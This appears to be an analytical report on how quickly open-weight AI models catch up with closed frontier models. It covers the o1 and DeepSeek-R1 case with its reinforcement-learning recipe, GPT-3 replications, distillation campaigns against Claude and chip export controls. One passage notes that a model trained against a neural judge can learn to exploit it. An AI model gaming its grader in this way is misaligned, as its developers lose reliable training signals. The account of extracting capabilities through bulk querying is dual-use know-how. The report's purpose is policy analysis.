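AISI interprets the lag as time to prepare. Defenders who can use the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before similar capabilities become available without the same safeguards. AISI estimates the lag at four to seven months and concludes that this is a short time.

Defenders need to know how long open models will take to match today's closed models, but AISI measured how long ago closed models were at the level open models have reached now. The two lags are equal if open models keep improving as fast as closed models did before them, but they can differ greatly after a sudden jump at the frontier.

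Suppose open models are four points behind and closed models have been gaining one point a month. The backward-looking lag is four months. Then a developer releases a closed model that is six points better than the previous one. The next day, the backward-looking lag is still about four months, because that is how long ago closed models passed the open models' current level. But open models now need to gain ten points to match the new model, which will take ten months at one point a month.

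Something like this happened in April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had measured. GLM-5.2, released in June, lagged by only about four months on CAISI's cyber score, but it scored 21 percent on CAISI's run of ExploitBench, compared with 57 percent for Mythos Preview. AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat the April jumps.

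The short estimate turned out to be about right, at least on ExploitBench. Four to seven months from 7 April is early August to early November, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. One model's result on one public benchmark is weak evidence for a general rule, and GLM-5.3 had not caught up with the April models on Epoch AI's wider index. A defender planning for the worst should still use the shorter estimate, because attackers need only one of the skills to spread early.

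Preparation time also depends on who has access. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a group of trusted defenders, who could start preparing in April. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Companies outside the group could benefit from the repairs only after developers had written them and the companies had installed them. A company that had to wait for a public model to check its own software had less time than the full lag, because it started later and attackers could still download GLM-5.3 on the same date.

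## From o1 to DeepSeek-R1: imitation after an announcement and a paper

The cyber tests show how long followers took to match a skill but not how they did it, which is better documented in an older case. OpenAI announced o1-preview, the first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024 and did not disclose its method. DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, 130 days (4.3 months) later, on 20 January 2025, together with a paper on how it had trained the model. Whether that interval is a diffusion time depends on what DeepSeek learned from OpenAI and what it already had.

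### The sequence

OpenAI announced o1-preview in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) and disclosed that it had trained the model with large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts and the successful ones become more likely. The training worked on the model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before an answer. In a talk with the same title, posted on 4 October, OpenAI's researchers added that o1 breaks problems into smaller steps and corrects its own errors. OpenAI did not publish the algorithm, the reward or the data, and it hid o1-preview's reasoning from users.

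On 20 November DeepSeek opened R1-Lite-Preview to users of its chat service, without releasing weights or a paper. DeepSeek (2024) claimed that the model matched o1-preview on AIME and MATH, two sets of competition mathematics problems. *Reasoning Revealed*, a newsletter article, reports DeepSeek's figures, in which R1-Lite-Preview solved 52.5 percent of the AIME problems, compared with 44.6 percent for o1-preview, and led on three of six reasoning benchmarks.

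| Step | Date | Days since previous step | Days since o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announces o1-preview | 12 Sep 2024 | | 0 |
| DeepSeek opens R1-Lite-Preview to users | 20 Nov 2024 | 69 | 69 |
| DeepSeek releases V3, which shares its base model with R1 | 26 Dec 2024 | 36 | 105 |
| DeepSeek releases R1 with weights and paper | 20 Jan 2025 | 25 | 130 |
| DeepSeek releases an improved R1 | 28 May 2025 | 128 | 258 |

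The date of imitation depends on which row is used. DeepSeek had caught up with o1-preview on AIME after 69 days. On SemiAnalysis's composite score for reasoning models, R1 was still 12.1 points short, and only the improved May version closed the gap, after 8.5 months. On WeirdML, no open model had matched o1 after eleven months.

The R1 paper compares the model with a later version of o1, dated 17 December, which would make the lag 34 days. DeepSeek had matched that version in mathematics, with R1 scoring 79.8 percent on AIME to o1's 79.2, but R1 still trailed on graduate-level science (71.5 percent to 75.7) and on a test of factual recall (30.1 percent to 47.0).

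There is less evidence about who then copied R1. The three Chinese developers that had roughly matched R1 on WeirdML by August 2025 took at most about seven months, but that doesn't prove they used DeepSeek's recipe. They could also run R1 itself and train on its answers, which its licence allowed, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*.

### How R1 works

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models. R1-Zero was the experiment that showed the method worked, and R1 was the version for users. Both start from V3-Base, a language model with 671 billion parameters that had been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text but had no special training in reasoning.

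To train R1-Zero, DeepSeek gave the model questions with checkable answers and had it write 16 attempts at each. A program compared each mathematical answer with the known solution or ran the code against tests. Correct attempts earned a reward, and so did attempts in the required format. The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compared each attempt with the others at the same question:

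advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If all 16 attempts have the right format and 4 are correct, each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely, without needing a human to show the model how to reason. It also limits the size of each update.

If all 16 attempts at a question fail, they earn the same reward, and the model learns nothing from that question. The method therefore needs a base model that already succeeds sometimes. R1-Zero solved 15.6 percent of AIME problems at the start of training. If its chance of success had been the same on every problem, 93 percent of groups of 16 attempts would have contained at least one correct answer. With a 1 percent chance of success, only 15 percent of groups would have contained one.

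After 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero solved 77.9 percent. Its answers had become much longer, and it had started to check its work and try other approaches. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

DeepSeek fixed this in R1 by training in four stages. It first trained V3-Base on thousands of readable examples, then applied reinforcement learning with an extra reward for staying in one language. It used the resulting model to generate solutions, kept about 600,000 correct ones, added 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing, and trained on the whole collection. A last round of reinforcement learning added rewards for helpful and harmless answers. Training on the readable examples initially lowered the AIME score to 59.0, and the later stages raised it to 79.8.

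The order of the training stages also matters. In the last stage, a neural network judged some of the answers, and a model can learn to exploit such a judge. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains that using one was feasible only once the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning solid.

### What DeepSeek had to discover

Many of the techniques used in R1 were public before o1. DeepSeek's researchers had published GRPO, a variant of a 2017 algorithm that needs less compute, in early 2024, and researchers had been prompting models to write out their reasoning since 2022. OpenAI did not say in its announcement which combination of techniques worked. A company trying to reproduce o1 might have rewarded each step of the reasoning, as OpenAI had in earlier published research, or collected many human-written solutions. DeepSeek found that rewarding correct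 final answers was enough if the base model was good.

The last condition limits how far a published recipe can spread a capability. Guo and colleagues also tried pure reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-32B, a much smaller model from Alibaba, and it scored 47.0 percent on AIME, 31 points below R1-Zero. This was about as good as QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model Alibaba released in 2024, before the R1 paper. So for a company with a base model of that size, the recipe added little to what Alibaba had already worked out.

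The final training was quick. R1-Zero took 198 hours on 512 chips and R1 took about 80, which together is less than 12 of the 130 days. Guo and colleagues put the cost at $294,000, including the creation of training data but not V3-Base or earlier experiments, such as a pilot on a model with 30 billion parameters. (Their paper has grown since. It now includes tests of models newer than R1, so followers probably did not have all these details in January 2025.)

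R1-Lite-Preview also had fewer parameters than R1, so DeepSeek seems to have had a working method on a smaller model by November. V3 came out only in late December, and R1 followed 25 days later. Part of the 4.3 months may therefore be the time DeepSeek took to finish V3, its next base model, which it would have built anyway.

### Imitation or parallel work

A capability can reach a rival through the news that something works, a published method, released weights, or people who change employers, and these channels differ greatly in speed. Released weights make a capability available at once to anyone with the hardware to run them, so those users could have R1's capability from 20 January. A published method spreads a capability only as fast as followers can train their own models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of a three-month training run, during which the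 leader keeps improving even if the follower knew the method from the first day.

Between September and January, DeepSeek had neither OpenAI's weights nor its method. There is no public evidence that anyone brought the method from OpenAI to DeepSeek, though people do carry knowledge between companies. According to *High Stakes for Nations in the Great AI Race*, AI companies recruit one another's staff for the "secret sauce", and this spreads knowledge slowly and at high cost. DeepSeek's author list for R1 marks at least five contributors as having since left the team.

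The other help DeepSeek could have had from OpenAI was the news that reasoning models worked, along with whatever it learned from the outputs of OpenAI's models through distillation. Epoch AI compares the effect of such news to that of the first four-minute mile, because other laboratories put effort into a goal once they know someone has reached it. It also gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team that knew only the outline of the design built a similar program, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. This imitation was also incomplete, since RoseTTAFold scored 80 percent on a measure of accuracy where AlphaFold 2 scored 90.

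But DeepSeek may already have been heading for R1. Its GRPO paper had used reinforcement learning on mathematics months before o1-preview, and V3-Base's training data ends in July 2024. Other laboratories had similar interests. Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, introduces its podcast interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* by describing the combination of language models with reinforcement learning as a long-standing goal of many leading laboratories. SemiAnalysis recalls that by mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing research on having models compute for longer before answering.

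Epoch AI also reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models about two weeks after o1's announcement. If that is true, Anthropic must already have had nearly everything it needed.

The announcement counts as diffusion only if it made R1 arrive earlier than it otherwise would have. If DeepSeek would have finished R1 in March 2025 without any news of o1, the announcement saved it two months. If DeepSeek would have needed until September, the announcement saved it eight. The observed interval is 4.3 months in both cases. In the catch-up equation, most of the progress in the March case comes from a, the follower's own growth, while much more of it comes from diffusion in the September case.

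The evidence fits the March case better. DeepSeek had the algorithm, the staff and the plan for a base model before September, and a team starting from nothing would be very unlikely to have a competitive preview ready in 69 days. OpenAI's o1 probably changed DeepSeek's priorities. This is a judgement about one company's plans, and internal documents could prove it wrong.

As with Mythos Preview, the lead probably began before the public announcement. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI had probably finished developing o1 some time before announcing it, and SemiAnalysis notes that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release.

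### The replications of GPT-3

In an earlier case, OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3 in May 2020 but did not release the weights. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's study for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, found that DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, after seven months, and that Meta completed the first successful deliberate replication, OPT-175B, after 23 months. EleutherAI, a research collective, had also tried to replicate GPT-3 but had not succeeded by late 2022.

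Cottier defines replication strictly, as training a model with the same architecture as the original and performance within 2 percent of it. R1 doesn't qualify, since OpenAI never disclosed o1's architecture. Gopher is a fairer comparison. It came from what Cottier calls incremental research, in which a developer makes small changes to existing methods and gets a comparable or better result. *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, another part of the study, finds that this was the main way developers obtained models like GPT-3 until OPT-175B appeared.

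The seven months also exclude the time DeepMind waited to publish its paper on Gopher. Cottier estimates that delay at about nine months, so anyone relying on publications would have measured a gap of at least 16 months.

The full replication of GPT-3 took five times as long as R1 did, even though GPT-3's method was public and o1's was not. Cost explains much of the difference. Cottier estimates that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million and the whole project $49 million in computing alone. By 2022, Meta could do the final run for $1.7 million, partly because chips had improved. DeepSeek could add reasoning to a model it already had for a fraction of that.

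Google and DeepMind could afford the computing in 2020, but Cottier believes they held back because they had not realised how useful models like GPT-3 were and how reliably larger ones would improve. This supports the idea that news of a success matters most to followers who already have the means. Cottier estimated that, without the papers, another developer would have needed six months to discover GPT-3's capabilities or the scaling laws behind them, with a 90 percent interval of 1 to 18 months. Calculating a diffusion rate requires an estimate of this delay, and the wide interval shows how hard it is to know.

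### Has secrecy slowed followers down?

In 2022 Cottier was 70 percent confident that the leading developers would publish less about language models. Developments since then mostly fit his forecast, though the evidence here is individual decisions rather than a count of what laboratories withhold. OpenAI disclosed almost nothing about how it trained GPT-4 and little about o1. Epoch AI reports that by April 2026 Alibaba was keeping its best models closed and Meta was moving the same way, although Meta planned to offer open versions eventually. But Baidu abandoned its commitment to closed models with ERNIE 4.5, citing DeepSeek as a reason, and DeepSeek still publishes long technical reports.

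The time it took open-weight models to match leading models fell as leaders published less, which suggests that secrecy was not the main obstacle for followers.

| Leading model | Did the developer publish the method? | Open-weight match | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | largely | OPT-175B | 23 |
| GPT-4 | no | Llama 3.1 405B | 13 to 16 |
| o1-preview | no | R1, or its improved version | 4.3 to 8.5 |
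| Claude Opus 4.5 | no | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | no | GLM-5.2 | 6 |

SemiAnalysis, the source of the last two intervals and the 8.5-month figure, sees catch-up time halving with each era of AI. Three eras are little evidence for that pattern, especially since GPT-5.2's interval is closer to three quarters of o1-preview's than to half, and the benchmarks change from row to row. Still, nothing here suggests that replication has become slower.

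Secrecy may still slow imitation. By 2026 more companies were trying to imitate the leaders, with better chips and with stronger models whose outputs they could train on, so the intervals might have shrunk even faster if leaders had published everything. Cottier thinks the delays of four months before the GPT-3 paper and nine months before the Gopher paper slowed diffusion significantly, though he did not estimate by how much.

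Secrecy may also raise followers' costs before it delays their releases. Epoch AI finds that MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese followers, use much more computing on experiments than on final training runs. If they could learn everything from the leaders, they would need far fewer experiments.

A follower that publishes its methods also helps the leader. OpenAI could read R1's paper as easily as Alibaba could, and Epoch AI points out that large laboratories still follow the academic literature. In the catch-up equation, knowledge flows only from leader to follower, so the equation overstates how much diffusion narrows the gap when the leader publishes little and the follower publishes a lot.

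### Using a famous interval as a parameter

R1 became famous partly because it surprised people. *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights*, published on the day of the November preview, says its author had thought Chinese companies were at least a year behind. If DeepSeek had taken fourteen months, as that view implied, few people would remember the date. EleutherAI's attempt at GPT-3 is much less famous, and so is Meta's slow progress. Meta had far more money than DeepSeek and could read R1's paper, but according to SemiAnalysis, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ended the momentum that R1 had given open models.

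Even an accurate record of who matched o1 first would give only the fastest follower's time. Suppose five companies try to match it, and each takes between 4 and 24 months, with every time in that range equally likely. The average time is 14 months, but the fastest company takes 7.3 months on average. A model of the United States' lead over China can use the fastest time, because only one Chinese company has to catch up. For OpenAI's lead over one particular rival, a model needs a time closer to the average.

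Even setting selection aside, one interval is weak evidence about a rate. In the jump form of diffusion, a single wait of 4.3 months is consistent, at the 90 percent level, with average waits from 1.4 months to seven years. That calculation also assumes that 4.3 months is the right measurement, but other tests of the same models give intervals from 69 days to more than eleven months.

The 4.3-month figure is mainly evidence of how fast a follower can be when it already has a strong base model, a suitable algorithm and tasks with checkable answers. A cautious planner can use it as a near-worst case for breakthroughs of that kind, but it should not be used as the diffusion time in a race model. Estimating the usual speed would require a list of breakthroughs chosen before anyone knew how quickly rivals would follow, with failed and unfinished imitations included as intervals with no observed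 end.

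## Distillation: how much of the catching up it explains

A follower that has neither a leader's weights nor its methods can still learn from the leader's answers. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. American companies and officials accuse Chinese developers of doing this on a huge scale. If distillation explains most of the catching up, leaders have some control over δ, because they can restrict access to their models but can't take back a published paper. If it explains little, leaders that restrict access would lose customers without delaying followers much.

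### Probabilities, answers and grades

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and then draws one. Distillation originally meant training the student to match this whole list. If p is the teacher's probability for a token and q is the student's, training minimises

loss = −Σ p(token) × log q(token)

summed over the vocabulary. The loss is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

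A developer that has only the teacher's text can train the student to make each written token more likely. On average this pushes the student in the same direction as training on the teacher's full probabilities, but each example carries less information. Suppose the teacher gives "so" a probability of 70 percent, "thus" 20 percent and "hence" 10 percent. The student would get all three numbers at once from the full list, but only the word the teacher wrote from the text. Even after 100 draws at the same point, an estimate of the 70 percent would have a standard error of almost 5 points. Epoch AI considers it inaccurate to call this distillation, but most people now use the word that way.

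The teacher can also act as a grader. The student writes several attempts, the teacher scores them, and the student is trained on those scores, much as DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on scores from an answer-checking program. A score contains much less information than a written answer, but it applies to the student's own attempts. Judging an answer can be easier than writing one, so a student trained this way may be able to surpass its teacher.

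A closed service normally sells text, so its customers can collect answers and ask for grades but can't see the full probabilities. The terms of service may also forbid them to train a rival model on what they collect. The service may hide some of the text too. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Claude returns a coded reference in place of its raw reasoning, to make distillation harder. The reasoning is valuable to a follower. In the July 2026 podcast episode *Open models recap*, Lambert describes reasoning combined with tool use as perfect data for supervised training, in which a model imitates examples before reinforcement learning begins. With an open-weight teacher, anyone who runs the model can read its reasoning and compute its probabilities.

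### What the American companies report

The most detailed accusations come from Anthropic. In February 2026, its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed campaigns against Claude to three Chinese companies. By September the list had grown to seven, which Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) names as Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax. The table shows Anthropic's counts of exchanges, each a request and Claude's response.

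| Company | Report | Period | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | not stated | over 150,000 | |
| Moonshot | February | not stated | over 3.4 million | |
| MiniMax | February | not stated | over 13 million | |
| Alibaba | September | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | September | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | September | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
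| Z.ai | September | June and July | over 3.4 million | 56,000 |

According to *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities* (Kundu, 2026), Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in a June letter to two US senators, giving a count of 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. This period overlaps with the one in the table, so adding the two figures would count some exchanges twice.

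Other American developers have made similar but less detailed claims. OpenAI told a US House committee in February that DeepSeek employees had systematically collected its models' outputs, Just Security reports. Google cited a case of 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare. The US government goes further than any of these developers. In a joint advisory quoted by CyberScoop, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy.

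The accused companies have said little. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not answer CNBC's requests for comment, according to Adevărul's *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic*. The Chinese Embassy in Washington denied earlier accusations and said that Beijing takes intellectual property seriously (TechRadar, 2026). In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Chen and Zhang (2026) quote Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at SenseTime, one of the seven companies on Anthropic's list. Tian calls distillation a widely used technique and the accusations an attempt to hold China back, which is more a defence of the practice than a denial that it took place.

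Outsiders can't check Anthropic's logs, and Anthropic has an interest in the conclusion, since it sells closed models and campaigns for export controls on chips. Still, it says it traced some of the February traffic to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched MiniMax's campaign to that company's product plans. Several companies probably did collect Claude's answers in bulk. Anthropic gives no figure in its February report for how much their models gained, saying only that their advances depend "in significant part" on American models.

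The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a lab gained from distillation. Some of the traffic never became training data. Alibaba also used Claude to build its training infrastructure. Moonshot passed its own customers' requests to Claude and, as far as Anthropic could tell, saved at least some of the answers. But Anthropic can count only the exchanges it detects on its own service.

The counts also don't match the results. Anthropic attributes over six times as many exchanges to Alibaba as to Moonshot, yet Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max scored about a point less than Moonshot's Kimi K3 on Epoch AI's index. Z.ai has the smallest of the four September counts in the table, but it later released GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on cyber tests. Four companies with different chips, staff and data are too few to settle the matter, but if harvested answers were the main cause of the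 catching up, the counts would probably match the results more closely.

### What students gain in experiments

In the best experiment with published numbers, DeepSeek used its R1 model as the teacher and trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples (roughly 4 billion tokens). The scores are percentages of problems solved.

| Model | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
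|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Student with 32 billion parameters | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Student with 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Student with 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Student with 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

How much of R1's performance a small student model keeps depends on the test. The smallest student reaches 86 percent of R1's score on MATH but only 36 percent on AIME. Its GPQA score overstates its ability, because the questions have four options and guessing alone would score 25 percent.

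Pure reinforcement learning brought Qwen2.5-32B to 47.0 percent on AIME, while training the same base model on R1's answers brought it to 72.6 percent. Distillation therefore covered 78 percent of the distance between the reinforcement learning score and R1's own. A longer or better run of reinforcement learning might have narrowed the difference. Even so, 26 points is a large gain for a follower that has a mid-sized base model and is working on problems the teacher can already solve.

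These students appear to have learned through ordinary training on text, although Epoch AI describes them as having learned from R1's full probabilities. The training data was a collection of 800,000 written examples, and matching probabilities would have been awkward because Qwen and DeepSeek models split text into tokens differently. If text was enough, the result also applies to closed teachers, provided the follower can obtain their reasoning.

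Getting enough text does not seem difficult. Lambert has suggested about 10,000 tokens per exchange, and at that length 400,000 exchanges would supply as much text as DeepSeek used. Of the counts listed earlier, only DeepSeek's February count is below 400,000.

These gains may be narrower than they appear from the scores. Gudibande and colleagues found in 2023 that imitation copied a model's style more than its ability. The models distilled from R1 clearly gained ability too, at least on problems with checkable answers. But when Epoch AI converted their scores into savings of pre-training compute, it found a several-fold saving on GPQA and a saving of multiple orders of magnitude on MATH. Epoch AI is suspicious of a benefit that varies so much between tests.

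Evidence on broader ability is indirect. Olmo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit on how much distillation reduced the tokens needed. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini probably has several times fewer parameters than its teacher, GPT-5, yet voters choosing between the two preferred GPT-5 only about 56 percent of the time. But the mini models often do worse on tests of factual recall.

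It is also unclear how much the teacher's strength matters. Lambert says researchers who have looked into this have not found that the strongest model in a field makes the best teacher. He says the best open collection of reasoning examples still comes from QwQ-32B, an old and fairly small model from Alibaba, and that attempts to improve on that collection with newer teachers have failed. He doesn't know why, but suspects the student's earlier training may be the obstacle.

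None of these experiments covers long agentic tasks, which were among the main targets of the campaigns against Claude. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains in agentic work, coding and reasoning from fewer exchanges than the companies behind the campaigns had collected. It has not published the size of those gains, so outsiders can't estimate how many months of catching up they represent.

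### How far distillation can carry a follower

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* examines whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute can keep up by using it more efficiently. They can invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods or learn from the leaders' models. Only inventing better methods could take them past the frontier. All three can raise a follower's score, but they narrow the gap only if they help the follower more than the leader.

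Epoch AI doubts that followers catch up through their own inventions, since leaders can run more experiments and pay more for talent, and they produced most of the major advances, including reasoning models. Copying methods can help both leaders and followers. Distillation favors followers more than either of these, because a leader has no stronger rival to learn from. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation lets a follower reach broadly similar capabilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less.

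It gives four reasons for expecting the benefit to run out. A student model far smaller than its teacher loses some of the teacher's range. Distilled models may do well mainly on the benchmarks their developers had in mind. Leaders can withhold their strongest models or offer them only to selected customers. Strong reasoning in many different settings usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning. The size limit hardly applies to a model as large as Kimi K3, but the other three reasons do.

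Lambert argues that distillation has become less valuable, mainly because of reinforcement learning. A few years ago, he says, a developer could get close to the frontier by training on a million good transcripts, but trial and error has since become the most important part of training. He was responding to Ben Thompson of the technology newsletter Stratechery, who thinks distillation has become more valuable because a follower can have the strongest American models grade its own model's attempts.

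Lambert objects that having a frontier model grade every attempt in reinforcement learning would be extremely slow and expensive, and might not work better than a small grader built for the purpose. He recalls one developer reporting 20 to 40 million attempts in its final round.

Anthropic's data partly support both Thompson and Lambert. Anthropic caught DeepSeek using Claude as a grader, as Thompson's argument requires, but DeepSeek had sent only 150,000 exchanges by then, less than 1 percent of 20 million attempts. By July, DeepSeek was sending over 12 million exchanges in two weeks, so volume alone no longer rules out grading on that scale. But Anthropic's September report describes the later campaigns mainly as collecting reasoning for supervised training, which fits Lambert's account better.

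### Does distillation explain K3's weakness in cyber tests?

K3 came close to the best American models in office work and coding but was far behind them in cyber skills. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be the reason. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so a training set made of Claude's answers would contain few examples of that skill. scaling01 had proposed testing for distillation more broadly. If Chinese developers rely on it, their models should be weaker in cyber, chemical and biological tasks, where American companies filter the answers, than in other tasks.

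The test is clever because it predicts a pattern across skills, not just a high score. But the evidence for that pattern is mixed. K3 was also more than seven months behind on FrontierMath, though no safety filter blocks mathematics. Weakness on the hardest problems of any kind would explain both results. Moonshot may also have put little effort into cyber skills, since none of the 35 benchmarks in its launch post measured them.

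Z.ai's models fit the distillation explanation even less well. CAISI put GLM-5.2 six months behind overall but only about four months behind in cyber, the reverse of what the explanation predicts. GLM-5.3 then came close to Claude Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, although Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil any Mythos model. According to Infobae, Z.ai did try to extract cyber capabilities from Claude Fable 5, but gave up because of that model's defences and turned to the older Opus 4.6. Z.ai may have learned something from Opus, but much of the skill must have come from elsewhere, probably from its own training.

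Filters may not keep cyber skills out of a distilled model. Anthropic says that in its own research, distilled models could help with dangerous cyber and biological tasks even when the collected exchanges contained little on those subjects, because better general reasoning helps with those tasks too. If that is right, a model's cyber score is poor evidence of whether its developer used distillation.

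Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, says that Moonshot trained K3 on outputs from Fable 5, and Jacob Klein of Anthropic told CNBC that K3's development involved unauthorised use of the newest Claude. But Fable 5 came out only 37 days before K3, which left little time to collect its outputs and train on them. According to Anthropic's September report, only one of its distillation cases involved a Fable or Mythos model. If that case was Z.ai's failed attempt, whatever K3 learned from Claude came mostly from Opus.

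### Other reasons for the catching up

Chinese developers have other ways to gain on the leaders. Lambert and his co-host, Florian Brand, mention more computing power, small teams that concentrate on a single model, fewer customers to serve and, more recently, training data and practice tasks bought from outside suppliers. Some of those suppliers may sell the same material to American companies first, which would also spread capabilities, but in a way that a leader couldn't stop by closing accounts.

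scaling01 adds that catching up is easier than leading because the leader has already shown which direction works, and also lists training aimed at benchmarks, selection and luck.

scaling01 also tried to date the start of large-scale distillation by looking for a sudden acceleration. On the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese developers have improved faster than American ones since some time between August and October 2025. The Epoch Capabilities Index shows no such catching up. Distillation aimed at a few skills could produce this pattern, and so could training aimed at benchmarks, so the comparison can't tell them apart. The date is doubtful too, because the US agencies say the campaigns began in 2024. scaling01 doesn't think much of the estimate either, and concludes only that distillation's share is greater than zero.

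The history of open models is a better argument against distillation as the main cause. Lambert points out that if copying answers were enough, anyone could catch up with GLM or K3 by training on their outputs. Everyone had that opportunity with R1 from January 2025, and some Chinese developers caught up within months, but Meta did not. Distillation seems to help developers who are already good at the rest of model development.

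### What would measure its share

The closest thing to an estimate in months is Lambert's remark that samples from a leader can help a follower gain "a few months on a specific domain". He was speaking informally, and a gain in one domain may add much less to general capability. A modeller should therefore treat distillation's share of δ as unknown and test several values, including small ones.

Cutting off access to closed models would be a direct test, but the effect might be hard to see. Suppose the frontier rises by 14 points a year and a follower stays 8 points behind, gaining 8 points a year by itself and the other 6 from a δ of 0.75 (0.75 × 8). If closed models account for half of δ, a complete cutoff lowers it to 0.375 and slows the follower to 11 points a year at first. The gap grows to 9.4 points after six months and 10.5 after a year, so the backward-looking lag rises from 6.9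 months to 8.0 and then 9.0. The uncertainty in K3's score alone is worth about four months, so observing one follower for six months would reveal almost nothing.

A real cutoff would also take Claude away from companies that use it to write code or plan experiments, which would lower their own growth. But a follower that loses Claude can still distil from the best open-weight model, so the leader gains only to the extent that Claude is a better teacher than that model. If Lambert is right that stronger models are not reliably better teachers, that gain could be small.

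In June 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted Fable and Mythos, and Anthropic disabled public access to Fable, Kundu reports. This interruption is a messy test because Fable had been public for only a few days, and Opus, the main target of the campaigns, remained available. A more useful comparison would follow several developers over a longer period, some with access and some without, and check whether the gap widens most in the skills they had been copying.

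Models that a developer never offers to the public are another possible test. If distillation matters a great deal, followers should take longer to match these than to match public models. GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench 4.2 months after Anthropic announced it, no slower than the 4.8 months Kimi K2.6 took to match the public Claude Opus 4.5 on a different measure. But ExploitBench covers only one skill, and followers may be able to learn from a withheld model through public models derived from it. Fable 5, which is public, is probably a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview, as scaling01 suspects.

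The most informative study would be a controlled experiment in which a developer trains one copy of a base model on answers from the newest Claude and another on answers from an older open-weight model, then gives both the same reinforcement learning. Brand, who describes the supervised part of this comparison, doubts that any follower will publish it, because the paper would reveal how the follower obtained the data. Anthropic doesn't have that problem and has already run distillation experiments. If it published the two copies' scores on a broad index, anyone could convert the difference into months of progress. At the frontier's current pace, two points would equal about 1.7 months.

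## Compute controls: how much of the lag comes from chips

Compute controls are legal limits on the export or use of advanced AI chips and the equipment that makes them. The US government uses them to limit Chinese developers' access to the chips they need to train their own models. Chinese developers have far less computing power than American ones. Under plausible assumptions, a tenfold gap in compute would produce a lag of eight to ten months, which is at least as long as most measured lags. It is much harder to establish how much of the compute gap the controls cause.

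### What the rules restricted, and when

The controls began in October 2022 with a rule that required a licence to sell advanced AI chips anywhere in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes these rules, tightened them a year later, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* describes. From 17 November 2023, BIS used new technical limits to decide which chips needed a licence, and exporters had to notify it about some chips just below those limits. That month BIS also began to require licences for sales to companies with headquarters in China, wherever they operate. Late in 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* revised the limits on chips and on chipmaking equipment. Equipment rules affect the lag more slowly because they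 hold back Chinese chip production.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule that set licensing requirements for chips worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Quartz (2026) reports that Chinese companies may then have bought Blackwell chips, Nvidia's most advanced generation at the time, through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. On 31 May 2026, BIS clarified that its 2023 licence requirement based on a company's headquarters had applied all along. But Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026) explains that data centres could keep using chips they had already received. Any chips that Chinese companies obtained in the twelve months between the two announcements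 are therefore probably still in use.

BIS loosened the controls in January 2026, when it began considering applications to sell China the H200, an Nvidia chip one generation older than Blackwell. The rule (Federal Register, 2026) caps shipments of each approved chip to China and Macau at half the volume sold for use in the United States.

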